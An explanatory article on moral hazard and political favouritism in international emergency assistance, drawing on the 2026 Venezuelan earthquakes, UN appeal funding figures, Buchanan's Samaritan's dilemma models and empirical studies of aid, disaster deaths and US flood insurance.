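# Moral hazard and political manipulation in international emergency assistance

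## What is emergency assistance between states, and what could go wrong with it?

Emergency assistance is money, goods, experts or equipment sent to a state during or just after a crisis it cannot handle alone, such as an earthquake, a famine, a currency collapse or a reactor accident. The requesting state asks for help, and assisting states provide it directly or through an international body they fund. This assistance saves many lives, but it also changes both sides' incentives before and after a disaster. Economists and political scientists have long argued over how much harm those incentives cause.

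Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck Venezuela's northern coast less than a minute apart on the evening of 24 June 2026. The next day the government asked for help through the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, a standing arrangement for sending European rescue teams and equipment abroad. Within another day it had accepted ten search-and-rescue teams, two medical teams and 14 generators, according to DG ECHO's *Venezuela* (2026), a daily map from the European Commission's humanitarian department. Brazil, Cuba, Iran and the United States were among the governments that made offers directly to the foreign ministry in Caracas, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela taking steps to receive international assistance after earthquakes* (2026).

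*Situation Report No. 7 Earthquakes in Venezuela* (2026) lists 51 search-and-rescue teams from 28 countries at work by 29 June, with 2,276 people and 165 dogs. The report comes from OCHA, the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs, which tracks who is sending what in most large emergencies. On 8 July the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, asked governments for $296 million to help 1.3 million people over six months, according to UN News' *‘Help is coming’* (2026).

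Nine days later, OCHA and its partners had coordinated the delivery of more than 525 tonnes of supplies, and the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, had reached nearly 74,000 people. But Venezuela already had a humanitarian plan before the earthquakes, and less than 40% of the $931 million needed for the old and new needs together had arrived, according to Xinhua's *UN humanitarians step up quake relief efforts in Venezuela* (2026).

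### Who gives help, and how each of them decides

A single government can decide fastest because it needs no one else's agreement. Less than four hours after Venezuela's twin earthquakes, El Salvador's president announced that 300 rescue workers and paramedics were ready to leave. The United States sent rescue teams and troops, and within five days had committed $300 million. Both examples come from *Venezuela's Twin Earthquakes* (2026), a running account by AS/COA, a US policy organisation that covers Latin America. No general rule of international law obliges a government to send help or to treat all stricken countries alike.

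A government also chooses how much control to keep over the money it gives. Of the American money, $100 million went into a fund for Venezuela that OCHA coordinates, and another $100 million went to agencies and charities that the US government picked. A donor decides which projects get the money when it pays an agency directly, but leaves that decision to somebody else when it pays into the common fund.

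UN-coordinated appeals work more slowly and rely on written assessments and plans. UN agencies and charities first assess how many people in a country need help and what kind they need. They then decide how many they can realistically aim to reach, work out the cost, and write a response plan. OCHA adds the plans together and publishes the total. The appeal for 2027 covers 148 million people in 41 countries through 29 such plans, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). Governments choose which plans to fund and how much to give, and the UN cannot require them to pay. The UN also holds a modest reserve, the Central Emergency Response Fund, for the first days of a crisis. OCHA allocated $15 million from it to Venezuela two days after the earthquakes.

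The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency. Its Executive Board decides on these loans, with votes weighted by each member's financial stake. After Cyclone Ditwah struck Sri Lanka, the Board approved about $206 million in fast emergency financing (Central Bank of Sri Lanka, *IMF Executive Board Approves US$206 Million in Emergency Financial Support*, 2025).

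The Fund must first decide whom it recognises as a country's government, and its members' votes count here too. It resumed dealings with Venezuela in April 2026, guided by members holding a majority of the voting power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF, World Bank say restoring relations with Venezuela* (2026). The Fund added that this did not imply immediate financing. In July, Venezuela's interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, announced that $346 million had come from the Fund for earthquake recovery. This was apparently Venezuela's own money, not a rescue loan. Rodríguez spoke of the country's "own resources", which LatinNews' *Venezuela accesses IMF funds for earthquake response* (2026) takes to mean its reserve tranche. A member can readily draw on that claim because of its paid-in stake, as an IMF official explained in IntelliNews' *IMF confirms Georgieva-Rodríguez talks on Venezuela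 reserves*.

Under some treaties, states agree before any accident on how they will handle requests for help. The best-known example is the nuclear assistance convention of 1986, under which a state can ask others for help directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and any of them may decline. States have no comparable treaty for serious AI incidents.

### Help according to need

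Humanitarian agencies say that help should be given according to need. The Red Cross movement adopted this standard in 1965 as its principle of impartiality, under which relief takes no account of nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion, and the most urgent cases come first. The UN General Assembly made impartiality a guiding principle of humanitarian aid in 1991. In 2003 a group of donor governments pledged, in a statement on good humanitarian donorship, to allocate their money in proportion to need. The IMF instead lends according to a country's financing gap and its ability to repay.

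If donors kept to the principle, two equally bad disasters would draw equal help, regardless of who governed the two countries or how much media coverage the disasters received. This is hard to check because a headcount is a poor measure of need. The 2027 appeal comes to $250 for each person it aims to reach. For the Occupied Palestinian Territory, the figure is about $1,500, based on the $4.6 billion for some three million people reported in Global Issues. The difference could reflect favouritism, but it could equally reflect how much the people there have lost, since the UN describes millions struggling to secure shelter, food, water and health care.

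The amount per person can vary this much even within one country in one year. Venezuela's ordinary plan for 2026 came to about $115 a person, while the earthquake appeal came to about $230 a person for only six months. Anyone who wants to show that politics distorted aid must first estimate how aid would have been distributed based on need alone.

### How much money there is, and how much is missing

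Humanitarian funding from all sources fell from $43.3 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2024 and $20.5 billion in 2025, according to OCHA figures cited in Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025*. The article attributes the 2025 drop largely to the United States. The UN's coordinated appeals, which receive only part of this funding, had raised $10.61 billion of the $45.37 billion sought by the end of October 2025, 43% less than at the same point a year earlier, according to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025 Monthly Updates* (2025).

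The UN then asked for less. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) set the 2026 requirement at $33 billion for 135 million of the 239 million people in need, and marked $23 billion of that as the priority. The requirement for 2027 has risen again, to $37 billion.

Press reports from 7 December 2026 differ on how much of the 2026 appeal donors had paid. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) gives 45%, while Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) gives about 71%. The two percentages most likely have different denominators. About $16 billion would be 71% of the priority portion and just under half of the full $33 billion, which nearly fits both reports. OCHA's tracker uses the full amount. In April, its *Plan table* (2026) listed $6.81 billion of $33.33 billion, or 20.4%. By that measure, 45% is the better figure and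 the shortfall is about $18 billion.

Aid groups reached 95 million people under the 2026 plans, but another 31 million in severe need got nothing. During the 2025 cuts, food agencies in Somalia reduced the number of people they helped by 70%, according to OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure*. Many people who do receive aid get less of it. In Venezuela, aid groups had already halved food rations a year before the earthquakes.

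The cuts also make the appeals a less reliable guide to need. The UN refugee agency sought $8.5 billion for 2026 and had raised $2.9 billion by November. For 2027 it is asking for $7.1 billion, although displacement remains near its record high, as Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026) reports. The lower request probably reflects reduced funding from donors more than reduced need among refugees.

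### Moral hazard, fraud and favouritism

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, someone might own a $600 bicycle in a city where thieves take one in five each year. A $60 lock would cut the risk to one in twenty. Without insurance, the lock is worth buying because it saves the owner an average of $90 a year (15% of $600). If an insurer covers 80% of any theft, the owner stands to lose only $120. The lock then saves the owner $18 a year but still costs $60, so a sensible owner doesn't buy it. The other $72 of avoidable loss each year falls on the insurer and, through higher premiums, on everyone else with a policy.

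This owner has not lied, and if a thief takes the bicycle, the claim will be true. An owner who reports a $600 bicycle as worth $1,200, or who sells it and reports it stolen, commits fraud. A claims clerk who pays a cousin promptly and makes a stranger wait shows favouritism, though the policyholders may have done nothing wrong. These problems need different remedies. An insurer can require a better lock or have the bicycle valued, but neither step will stop the clerk from favouring relatives.

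Emergency assistance could create moral hazard in the strict sense by weakening prevention. Years before it requests help, a government may skimp on building inspections, flood walls or financial reserves because it expects foreigners to pay for much of the damage from a disaster. This expectation is reasonable to the extent that outsiders can't bear to refuse people in distress, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma.

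Venezuela was poorly prepared, but that would be moral hazard only if the government had prepared poorly because it expected a rescue. Many buildings in the stricken area were unreinforced brick or adobe, and the emergency services were short of excavators, as AS/COA describes. Years of economic collapse and mismanagement are enough to explain the missing excavators. Caracas also had little reason to count on help from Washington, which later became a leading donor, because the two governments had been at odds for most of two decades. UN appeals raise only about half of the money requested, which gives governments less reason to rely on them to cover losses, at least from disasters.

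Inflated claims are a risk during the crisis and in the weeks after it. A requesting government may overstate the damage to get more help. So may an aid agency, which often helps estimate the need and then spends the money that the estimate brings in. Exaggeration is possible because early figures are so uncertain. Venezuela's official death toll rose from 188 at noon on the day after the earthquakes to 1,943 by 29 June and nearly 5,000 by 17 July. Donors made many of their commitments in the first week.

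Rough damage figures can be too low as well as too high, though. In late June the Venezuelan government reported about 2,500 damaged buildings, while NASA researchers used satellite images to estimate that around 58,870 were likely damaged or destroyed. The official number was presumably a count in progress and the satellite number a statistical estimate, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone hid damage. A government's first count can differ this much from an outside estimate even when nobody is exaggerating.

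When help is steered toward allies, the fault lies with the assisting state, or with an international body that follows the wishes of its largest members. The requesting state may have prepared well and reported honestly, and still get little because of its alliances. A national government can show the same favoritism when it decides which districts receive relief.

Donald Trump promised to help Venezuela, saying "We will be there for our new and great friends", as quoted in IntelliNews' *Venezuela earthquakes kill 32, injure more than 700*. American forces had captured the country's former ruler, Nicolás Maduro, that January, and Washington was on good terms with his successor. The $300 million came from a government whose cuts had done the most to shrink humanitarian funding everywhere else. These facts are consistent with political steering, but also with a response to need, since the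 second earthquake was the strongest to hit Venezuela in 125 years and Cuba and Iran offered help as well. Telling the two apart would require knowing what Washington would have sent if Maduro had still been in power. A single disaster can't provide that comparison, so research on steering uses hundreds of them.

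## Why might a promise of rescue weaken prevention?

A government that expects a rescue is in much the same position as a bicycle owner with 80% insurance. An insurer, however, can charge a premium and refuse to pay if the bicycle was left unlocked. Assisting states usually charge nothing beforehand, and few would refuse help after an earthquake because the government had neglected its building inspections.

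The economist James Buchanan described the helper's side of this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay reprinted in *The Independent Review* in 2025. Buchanan was writing about social problems in rich countries, and thought modern people might be "simply too compassionate" for their own good. According to Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, he was also the first to model the problem as a game between two players.

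### Buchanan's game

The reasoning about a helper who decides whether to give and a recipient who decides whether to work also applies to precautions. As Econlib, an economics website, summarises the argument, people who expect a bailout when a risky decision goes wrong are likely to take fewer precautions. For a state, precautions can include inspecting buildings, raising flood walls or keeping financial reserves.

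Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). These are ranks and not sums of money, so a 4 isn't twice as good as a 2. Buchanan called one version of the game the active Samaritan's dilemma. Sescon reproduces its rankings, with the helper's rank first in each pair:

| | Recipient makes an effort | Recipient makes little effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper gives** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
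| **Helper refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper prefers giving to refusing whether the recipient makes an effort (4 versus 2) or makes little effort (3 versus 1). The recipient can work this out, so it only has to compare the two outcomes in the top row, where the helper gives. It ranks little effort (4) above effort (3), so it makes little effort. The helper ends up with its second-best outcome and can't improve on it by refusing.

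Faria and Arce (2018), in *On the Samaritan's Dilemma, Foreign Aid, and Freedom*, treat the dilemma between donor and recipient states as a problem of motivation, not of deception or missing information. A donor may know exactly how few buildings a government inspected and still send rescue teams, so better monitoring alone would not solve the problem.

Announcing a refusal in advance doesn't help the helper either. The recipient would then make an effort, because 2 beats 1, but the helper would get 2 when it could have had 3 by giving. A promise to help only a recipient that has made an effort would work better. The recipient would then choose between 3 and 1 and make the effort, and the helper would get its 4. But if a recipient neglects its precautions anyway, the helper must accept its worst outcome to keep its word, even though giving would still bring it a 3.

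In the passive version, the helper would rather keep its money if the recipient can cope alone, but gives if the recipient would otherwise go under. The following rankings have that pattern:

| | Recipient makes an effort | Recipient makes little effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper gives** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Helper refuses** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes. Either the recipient makes an effort and the helper keeps its money, or the recipient makes little effort and the helper pays. Which one occurs depends on who moves first. If the helper can commit first, it will refuse to pay, leaving the recipient to make an effort. If the recipient moves first, it will make little effort, knowing that the helper will then prefer paying (2) to watching it fail (1). Sescon compares the helper's position to that of someone facing a ransom demand.

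Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, proves this for a passive version in which both players can choose any amount. Call the recipient's effort *x*, the donation *y* and the recipient's welfare *U*. If the donation is already fixed, the recipient works until a little more effort would bring no further gain, which is where ∂*U*/∂*x* = 0. If the donation comes later and depends on how needy the recipient looks, the condition becomes

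∂*U*/∂*x* + (∂*U*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*x*) = 0.

More money makes the recipient better off, so ∂*U*/∂*y* is positive. The helper gives less to a recipient that has earned more, so d*y*/d*x* is negative. The sum is therefore negative at the old level of effort, and the recipient gains by working less.

In emergency assistance, donors nearly always act after the government they are helping. A government writes its building code decades before an earthquake, for example, and donors decide what to send in the days after it.

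### Whether altruism is enough

In the active game, the gift costs the helper the same whether or not the recipient works, and a recipient that has the gift would rather not work. A helper who cared only about the recipient's welfare should therefore be content for it not to work. Buchanan's helper wants the recipient to work, so, as Dijkstra points out, this helper must care directly about what the recipient does.

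Dughera and Marciano (2023) similarly find, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma. Their model adds a term for the displeasure of helping someone who doesn't reciprocate. They also find that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show what Buchanan called strategic courage, the willingness to bear the pain of refusing help now to encourage better behaviour later.

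Between states, the donor's displeasure may have a simpler source. Buchanan's recipient is one person, while a state requesting aid consists of a government that skimped on flood walls and a population that lives behind them. A donor who cares only about the population will still want more prevention than the government wants. But refusing aid is also harder to justify, because it hurts people who didn't set the budget.

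### Binding oneself in advance

A threat to refuse help can be sensible before a disaster but not worth carrying out afterward, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Buchanan's remedy was for the helper to bind itself in advance. According to Sescon, the helper does this by publishing rules that make help depend on the recipient's conduct and by handing the decision to an agent instructed to apply them. Such a rule is precommitted if the helper fixes it before the crisis.

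Refusing help also hurts the helper, and Buchanan doubted that people would put up with this. Marciano (2022) explains in *Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, a ProMarket article, that people compare costs and benefits over too short a period. Governments have the added difficulty that the minister who announces a strict rule may have left office by the time of the disaster, and the successor can waive it. Faria and Arce give their model only two periods partly because elected governments cannot commit to long-term criteria for aid.

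Faria and Arce cite a result by the economist Jakob Svensson that a donor who cannot see how much a recipient has reformed can do better by delegating the decision to an agent less altruistic than itself. The donor would do better still if it could commit directly. An aid agency that measures its success by the amount it delivers might be a poor choice of agent. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* applies Buchanan's game to aid organisations and links perverse results to their standing commitment to transfer resources.

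Cuba is Faria and Arce's main example of what happens when help stops. The Soviet Union, Venezuela and Brazil supported its government in turn, and Cuban leaders had little reason to reform because they knew these patrons wanted to preserve the communist system. When Soviet support ended, the government legalised small private businesses in various sectors between 1993 and 1995. This fits Buchanan's prediction that recipients make more effort when help is refused. But Cuba had relied on a steady subsidy for three decades, and a state that might receive one relief package after an earthquake has much less to rely on.

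### Saving too little, and insurance instead of cash

Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull applied the same logic to saving in *Altruism and Time Consistency* (1988). In their model, people who care about one another consume and save in one period and can make gifts in the next. Someone who expects a gift has a reason to spend too much in the first period and reach the second poor. Both giver and recipient can end up worse off than they need to be.

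Suppose a government has 100 to spend over two years and prefers steady spending. Without aid, it would spend 50 a year. If a donor will ensure it can spend at least 40 in the second year, it may spend all 100 in the first and collect 40 in the second. Had the donor given the 40 at the start, the government could have spent 70 a year, at no extra cost to the donor. But the donor can't just pay early, because the government may spend all 140 at once and need rescuing again. Lindbeck and Weibull saw this as an argument for compulsory saving, such as a state pension. The nearest equivalent between states would be a rule requiring governments to hold disaster reserves.

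Stephen Coate's *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (1995) models rich people who care about poor people at risk of a large loss. If the government gives the poor cash, they may buy no insurance and count on private charity if the loss occurs. Even if the government keeps its own promises, it cannot stop private citizens from giving. Coate concludes that the government can do better by giving the poor insurance instead of cash. The insurance pays out if the loss occurs, so the poor no longer depend on a gift, and the government can set the amount of coverage in advance.

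A donor could pay for a poor state's disaster insurance in place of some later relief. The state would then be insured, but it might still not build a flood wall. An insured state gains from prevention only if its premium falls when it builds the wall. If the donor pays the whole premium, however high, the state gains nothing from lowering it.

### A worked example

Suppose a state faces a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost it 100, and spending 6 on prevention would cut that chance to 10%. Prevention would reduce the state's average loss from 20 to 10. That saving is more than the 6 spent on prevention, so an unaided state invests.

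If an assisting state will cover half of any loss, prevention saves the requesting state only 5. That is less than the 6 it costs, so the requesting state no longer invests.

| | Requesting state's expected cost | Assisting state's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief, no prevention | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| No relief, prevention | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Half relief, no prevention | 10 | 10 | 20 |
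| Half relief, prevention | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Half relief, prevention cost split equally | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The requesting state pays 10 instead of 11 if it neglects prevention, but the assisting state pays 5 more. The total rises from 16 to 20 because the disaster is now twice as likely. Outside help has reduced the recipient's own prevention, an effect called crowding out.

Let *s* be the share of the loss that relief covers. Prevention then saves the requesting state (1 − *s*) × 10, which equals the cost of 6 when *s* is 0.4. The state therefore stops investing once relief covers more than 40% of the loss.

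More generally, relief discourages prevention when it covers more than 1 − *C*/*B* of the loss, where *C* is the cost of prevention and *B* is the average loss it avoids. If prevention cost 2, that share would be 80%. If it cost 9, it would be 10%. Modest relief therefore discourages mainly the measures that were barely worth taking, and losing those does little harm. At a cost of 9, skipping prevention raises the total only from 19 to 20.

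The assisting state can do better by helping to pay for prevention than by waiting for the disaster. With half relief, prevention would save it 5 on average, so it gains by contributing any amount below 5. The requesting state needs only slightly more than 1 to make prevention worthwhile. If the assisting state contributes 3, each state's expected cost falls from 10 to 8.

With this equal split, each state bears half of every cost, including prevention, so both want to minimise the total. The economist Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem" describes a similar case, in which a selfish child maximises the family's income because a generous parent will share it out afterwards. Dijkstra shows that Becker's parent gets the best outcome by moving last, whereas Buchanan's helper has to move first. Becker's result holds if the child can't change the rate at which the parent trades its own welfare against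 the child's. When only money is at stake, that rate is always one to one. Relief that covers half the damage but none of the cost of prevention weakens the incentive to minimise total costs, because a state pays for prevention in full and receives less relief when it avoids damage.

Irrigation aid can similarly discourage farmers from maintaining their own canals. *Transmuting Samaritan's Dilemmas in Irrigation Aid* (Bruns, 2010) shows that rewarding joint investment can turn this dilemma into a game that both sides win.

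Sescon makes a related point, that the effect depends on the kind of help. A farming household might work four hours a day and still fall short of food. Food aid that only fills the gap leaves its hours unchanged, and a larger amount might cut them to two. A small tractor and training might raise them to eight if the household has enough land. Help causes Buchanan's problem only when it substitutes for effort. Money to rebuild a collapsed school substitutes for building it well in the first place, while training for building inspectors is most useful to a government that already employs them.

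Cost-sharing can still go wrong in several ways. The assisting state has to be able to check that the flood wall exists. It may also pay for a wall that the requesting state would have built anyway, which in this example is the case whenever relief covers less than 40% of the loss. A government may even delay a project in the hope that someone else will help fund it.

Prevention can also be harder to fund when several donors share the cost of relief. If ten states split the relief equally, prevention saves them 5 in total but only 0.5 each on average, so no single donor will make the contribution of slightly more than 1 that would change the requesting state's decision. They would all benefit from making that contribution together, but they would need a common fund or some other way to act jointly.

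### Losses that nobody can reimburse

The example has so far counted only damage that money can repair. Foreign governments can't compensate a country for deaths or return an ousted president to office. Let *U* be the value the government places on avoiding such losses, on the same scale as the material loss of 100. With half relief, prevention now saves the government 10% of (50 + *U*), which exceeds the cost of 6 if *U* is above 10. With full relief, it saves 10% of *U*, which exceeds the cost if *U* is above 60.

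A government that values avoiding deaths and staying in power at just over a tenth of the material damage would therefore invest in prevention even if foreigners paid for half the repairs. If it valued them at more than 60, it would invest even if foreigners paid for all the repairs.

Relief may also cover well under half of a country's losses. UN appeals cover urgent needs rather than the whole cost of rebuilding, and they are only about half funded. If an appeal was for a fifth of a country's losses and half of it was funded, relief would cover 10% of the losses. Relief at that level would discourage only the least valuable prevention. The worry is more serious for a currency crisis, because money can repair much more of the damage.

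This defence depends on how the government values the losses. A leader who faces no real elections, or whose supporters live far from the flood plain, may give the deaths little weight. *U* could then be small even in a disaster that kills thousands.

### Neglect without any promise of rescue

Voters can discourage prevention too. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. It also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

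At that rate of return, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%, so a government that cared only about the country's costs would turn down the investment only if outsiders were going to cover more than that share of the losses. The $15 is an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less. Even so, expected rescue doesn't explain well why governments neglect investments this good, and the lack of any reward from voters explains it better.

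This finding also weakens part of the argument about losses that nobody can reimburse. Fear of losing office encourages prevention only if voters punish leaders for disasters. If a leader can win voters back by handing out relief, a disaster is less likely to remove that leader from office. Relief from abroad could make this easier if voters give the leader credit for it.

Short terms in office have a similar effect. Suppose the 20% chance in the example is spread over twenty years, and a leader cares only about disasters during the next five. Prevention is then worth about 2.5 to the leader, a quarter of its full value of 10, but still costs 6, so the leader won't invest even if no foreign help is available. Withdrawing relief would leave the population worse off after a disaster without increasing prevention.

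An assisting state could still secure prevention by paying most of the cost. With half relief, prevention is worth only about 1.25 to the same leader. If the assisting state contributed 4.8, the leader would have to pay 1.2, which is just low enough to be acceptable. The assisting state would still come out slightly ahead because it expects to save 5 in relief.

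## Does expected disaster relief reduce prevention and insurance in practice?

Nobody keeps a worldwide count of flood walls, building inspections and evacuation drills, so economists studying whether aid weakens prevention have mostly counted deaths instead. A storm of a given strength should kill fewer people in a country that warned its population and enforced its building code. If equally strong storms kill more people in otherwise similar countries that have received more aid, weaker prevention is a plausible reason.

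Raschky and Schwindt (2016), in *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, applied this reasoning to 5,089 major disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They estimated how a country's past aid affected both the number of disasters it suffered and the number of people who died in them. The number of disasters is relevant because good prevention can keep a cyclone from becoming a disaster. They concluded from both measures that past aid crowds out protection, and that the effect appears stronger in poorer countries with weaker political institutions.

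### Storms, floods and earthquakes

In an earlier World Bank working paper, *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Raschky and Schwindt (2009) studied each type of disaster separately. They compared death tolls from 1980 to 2002, adjusting for the strength of each event and for the country's income, population, trade and geography.

They measured aid as all development aid per person in the previous year, because no comprehensive record of disaster relief existed. They assumed that a country used to aid in general will expect relief in an emergency. But development aid also pays for roads, telephones and sturdier houses, which save lives. And it can lead a government to cut its own spending on protection because donors have already supplied some, even if the government expects no future rescue. The estimates combine all these effects.

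Each figure below is roughly the percentage change in deaths associated with a 1% increase in aid. Standard errors are in parentheses. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| | Main estimate | Estimate using instruments |
|---|---|---|
| **Storms** | 0.79 (0.35) | 1.27 (0.62) |
| **Floods** | 0.10 (0.25) | 0.42 (0.62) |
| **Earthquakes** | −0.96 (0.75) | 1.28 (1.82) |

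Only the storm estimates are clearly different from zero. In the main estimate, 10% more aid is associated with about 8% more storm deaths, though the data are consistent with anything from 1% to 15%. Even this result loses statistical significance when the model includes colonial history.

Another version of the analysis looked separately at the chance that a flood kills anyone and the number of people killed. More aid was associated with a higher chance of a deadly flood but fewer total flood deaths. The authors suggest that aid limits the damage from floods but weakens the precautions that would have prevented deaths entirely.

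The difference between storms and earthquakes doesn't fit the theory well. The threshold in the previous section implies that relief should discourage expensive measures first. Earthquake-resistant building is expensive, while a government can save many lives cheaply by passing on storm forecasts, which international agencies often supply. Yet the evidence of crowding out is for storms. Perhaps poor countries had so little earthquake-resistant building that aid had nothing to crowd out, but the study doesn't test this.

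The link between aid and storm deaths may instead reflect the mix of countries in the 2009 sample. About a third of the storms struck rich countries such as the United States, Australia and Japan, a larger share than for floods or earthquakes. These countries receive no development aid and lose few people to storms. Unless the adjustment for income captures everything that makes them safer, including them would by itself make aid appear to increase deaths. The 2016 article avoids this problem by including only developing countries.

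### Whether aid causes the deaths

Aid also goes to countries that are already in trouble. Hurricane Mitch killed about 5,600 people in Honduras in 1998. Development aid to the country rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999, and was still about $640 million a year some time later, according to figures Raschky and Schwindt cite. If another hurricane then killed many Hondurans, high past aid and a high death toll would appear together even if the aid had not changed how Honduras prepared.

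Economists try to solve this problem with an instrument, something that affects how much aid a country gets but has no other connection to disaster deaths. They then use only the differences in aid that the instrument predicts. The 2009 paper's instruments were how often a country voted with the United States at the UN, its oil reserves and its gas production. The estimated effect for storms was larger with these instruments than without them.

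Oil is a doubtful instrument, though, because oil money can affect deaths independently of aid, either by paying for flood defences or by keeping in power a government that neglects them. For earthquakes, the instruments also predicted aid too weakly to be much use.

Aid could also seem to make disasters more frequent because of how disasters are counted. The 2009 paper uses EM-DAT, an international disaster database that includes an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads the government to declare an emergency or call for international help. A government with generous donors has more reason to ask for help, so the same small flood could count as a disaster in one country and not in its neighbour.

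How much help a government can expect also matters. *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters* (2014) found that aid typically rises by 18% after a large disaster, and that the increase covers only about 3% of the damage. The article cites an earlier estimate by the economist Dean Yang that aid ultimately covers 73% of hurricane damage in developing countries. A government that skimped on prevention because it expected a rescue would be making a bad mistake if aid covered 3% of the damage, but it might be making a reasonable bet if aid covered 73%.

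The stronger effect in poor, badly governed countries isn't conclusive evidence that expected relief crowds out prevention either. Weak governments may be quicker to rely on outsiders, but they are also vulnerable in ways that income figures and governance scores don't measure. Overall, the death tolls give some reason to suspect crowding out for storms, and much less for floods and earthquakes.

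### What governments do to prepare

*Institutional Capacity for Natural Disasters* (Bussell 2013) compares several explanations for why some governments prepare for disasters more than others, using interviews with more than 125 politicians, officials, aid workers and academics in ten African countries. Bussell judged that the evidence in eight of the ten countries went against the idea that expected aid discourages preparation.

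Ethiopia and Mozambique had both received a great deal of disaster aid, and this seems to have made their governments more eager to manage without it. After severe floods in 2000, Mozambique developed a specialised disaster agency with firm support from the central government. Togo's government did little to prepare for disasters, even though donors had withdrawn in the early 1990s and it expected little help.

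Kenya was the strongest case for crowding out. It had the highest income per person in its region and received $3.5 billion in aid in 2009, but spent very little of its own money preparing for disasters. Aid to people in its driest areas also gave them less reason to adapt or move away.

Interviews are a weak way to detect moral hazard, because few officials will admit to skipping flood defences in the hope that foreigners will pay for the damage. The count of eight is also somewhat generous. It includes Senegal, whose government spent little on preparedness while the World Bank and others paid for it. It also includes the Gambia, where many officials expected little aid and the government was building its own capacity, much as the theory predicts.

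Still, Bussell offers a sensible reason why aid might do less harm than the theory suggests. Many foreign agencies fund preparedness as well as relief and press governments to take part, so a government that works with them can't simply wait for the disaster.

Bussell's later book, *Shocks and Politics* (2025), adds Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and argues that rulers prepare when past disasters and a strong opposition make them fear for their position, and when the state can carry out their plans. Voters who have lived through a badly handled disaster can tell whether the government has improved by the next. During a severe cyclone in 2013, officials in the Indian state of Odisha found that people in areas hit by a cyclone in 1999 left readily, days in advance, while people elsewhere were much more reluctant. If experience also changes how people vote, some voters may reward preparedness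 after all, and the prospect of foreign relief would be only a small part of a leader's calculation.

### Flood insurance in the United States

Insurance is easier to study than prevention because every policy leaves a record. In the United States, a federal programme sells almost all household flood insurance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives grants to households with uninsured damage after some disasters. Buying less insurance because one expects such a grant is an example of charity hazard.

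A simple comparison of grants and insurance would be misleading. Where most people have insurance, fewer need grants, so low aid and high coverage go together for reasons unrelated to charity hazard. A big flood makes aid and coverage rise together, because it brings in grants and frightens people into buying insurance.

Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, dealt with this by using politics as an instrument. Places represented by members of the congressional subcommittees that oversee FEMA's spending tend to receive more aid, but a subcommittee seat doesn't affect a place's risk of flooding. Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021), in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, describe subcommittee membership as the 2018 article's source of variation in grants.

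Using data from 2000 to 2011, Kousky and colleagues found that grants reduced the average amount of insurance bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That was about 3% of average coverage, and more than the average flood grant of $2,984. But the reduction lowers the most the insurer will pay, so it matters only if the damage exceeds the new limit. These figures imply average coverage of around $150,000, which usually only a very bad flood would exceed.

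The grants did not change how many households had an insurance policy. Low-interest government loans had no systematic effect on insurance at all.

*Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2013), an earlier version of the study, covered only Florida from 2000 to 2009 and used election timing and swing counties as instruments. It found that raising the average grant by $1,000 lowered average insurance coverage by roughly $5,300 to $6,400. Coverage fell by nearly $18,700 in the postal areas with the largest grants but rose by more than $20,500 in those with the smallest. Kousky and her colleagues suggest that people who get a small grant learn how little the government pays, which may lead them to rely less on relief.

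Congressional seats are a better instrument than oil reserves, but they also have a flaw. Landry and colleagues mention another study that used the same seats to predict FEMA grants made both before and after disasters. If a subcommittee member secures money for flood protection, residents may buy less insurance because they face less risk. The estimated effect of relief would then include a drop in insurance that relief did not cause. Because that effect is only 3%, a modest error of this kind could account for a good part of it.

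### Why insurance can rise after aid

However, the first study of the question, published by Mark Browne and Robert Hoyt in 2000, found that people bought more flood insurance when their state received more disaster aid. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* similarly reports that, in the year after a county received federal payouts, the number of policies rose by 5.2% and their total insured value by 4.6%.

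Many of these buyers may have had no choice, because households in high-risk areas often have to buy flood insurance as a condition of receiving a grant. Suppose 40 of 100 households have insurance when a flood strikes, and ten uninsured households get grants that require them to buy it. If three of the original 40 then drop their policies in the hope of a grant next time, aid has caused charity hazard even though the number of policies has risen from 40 to 47.

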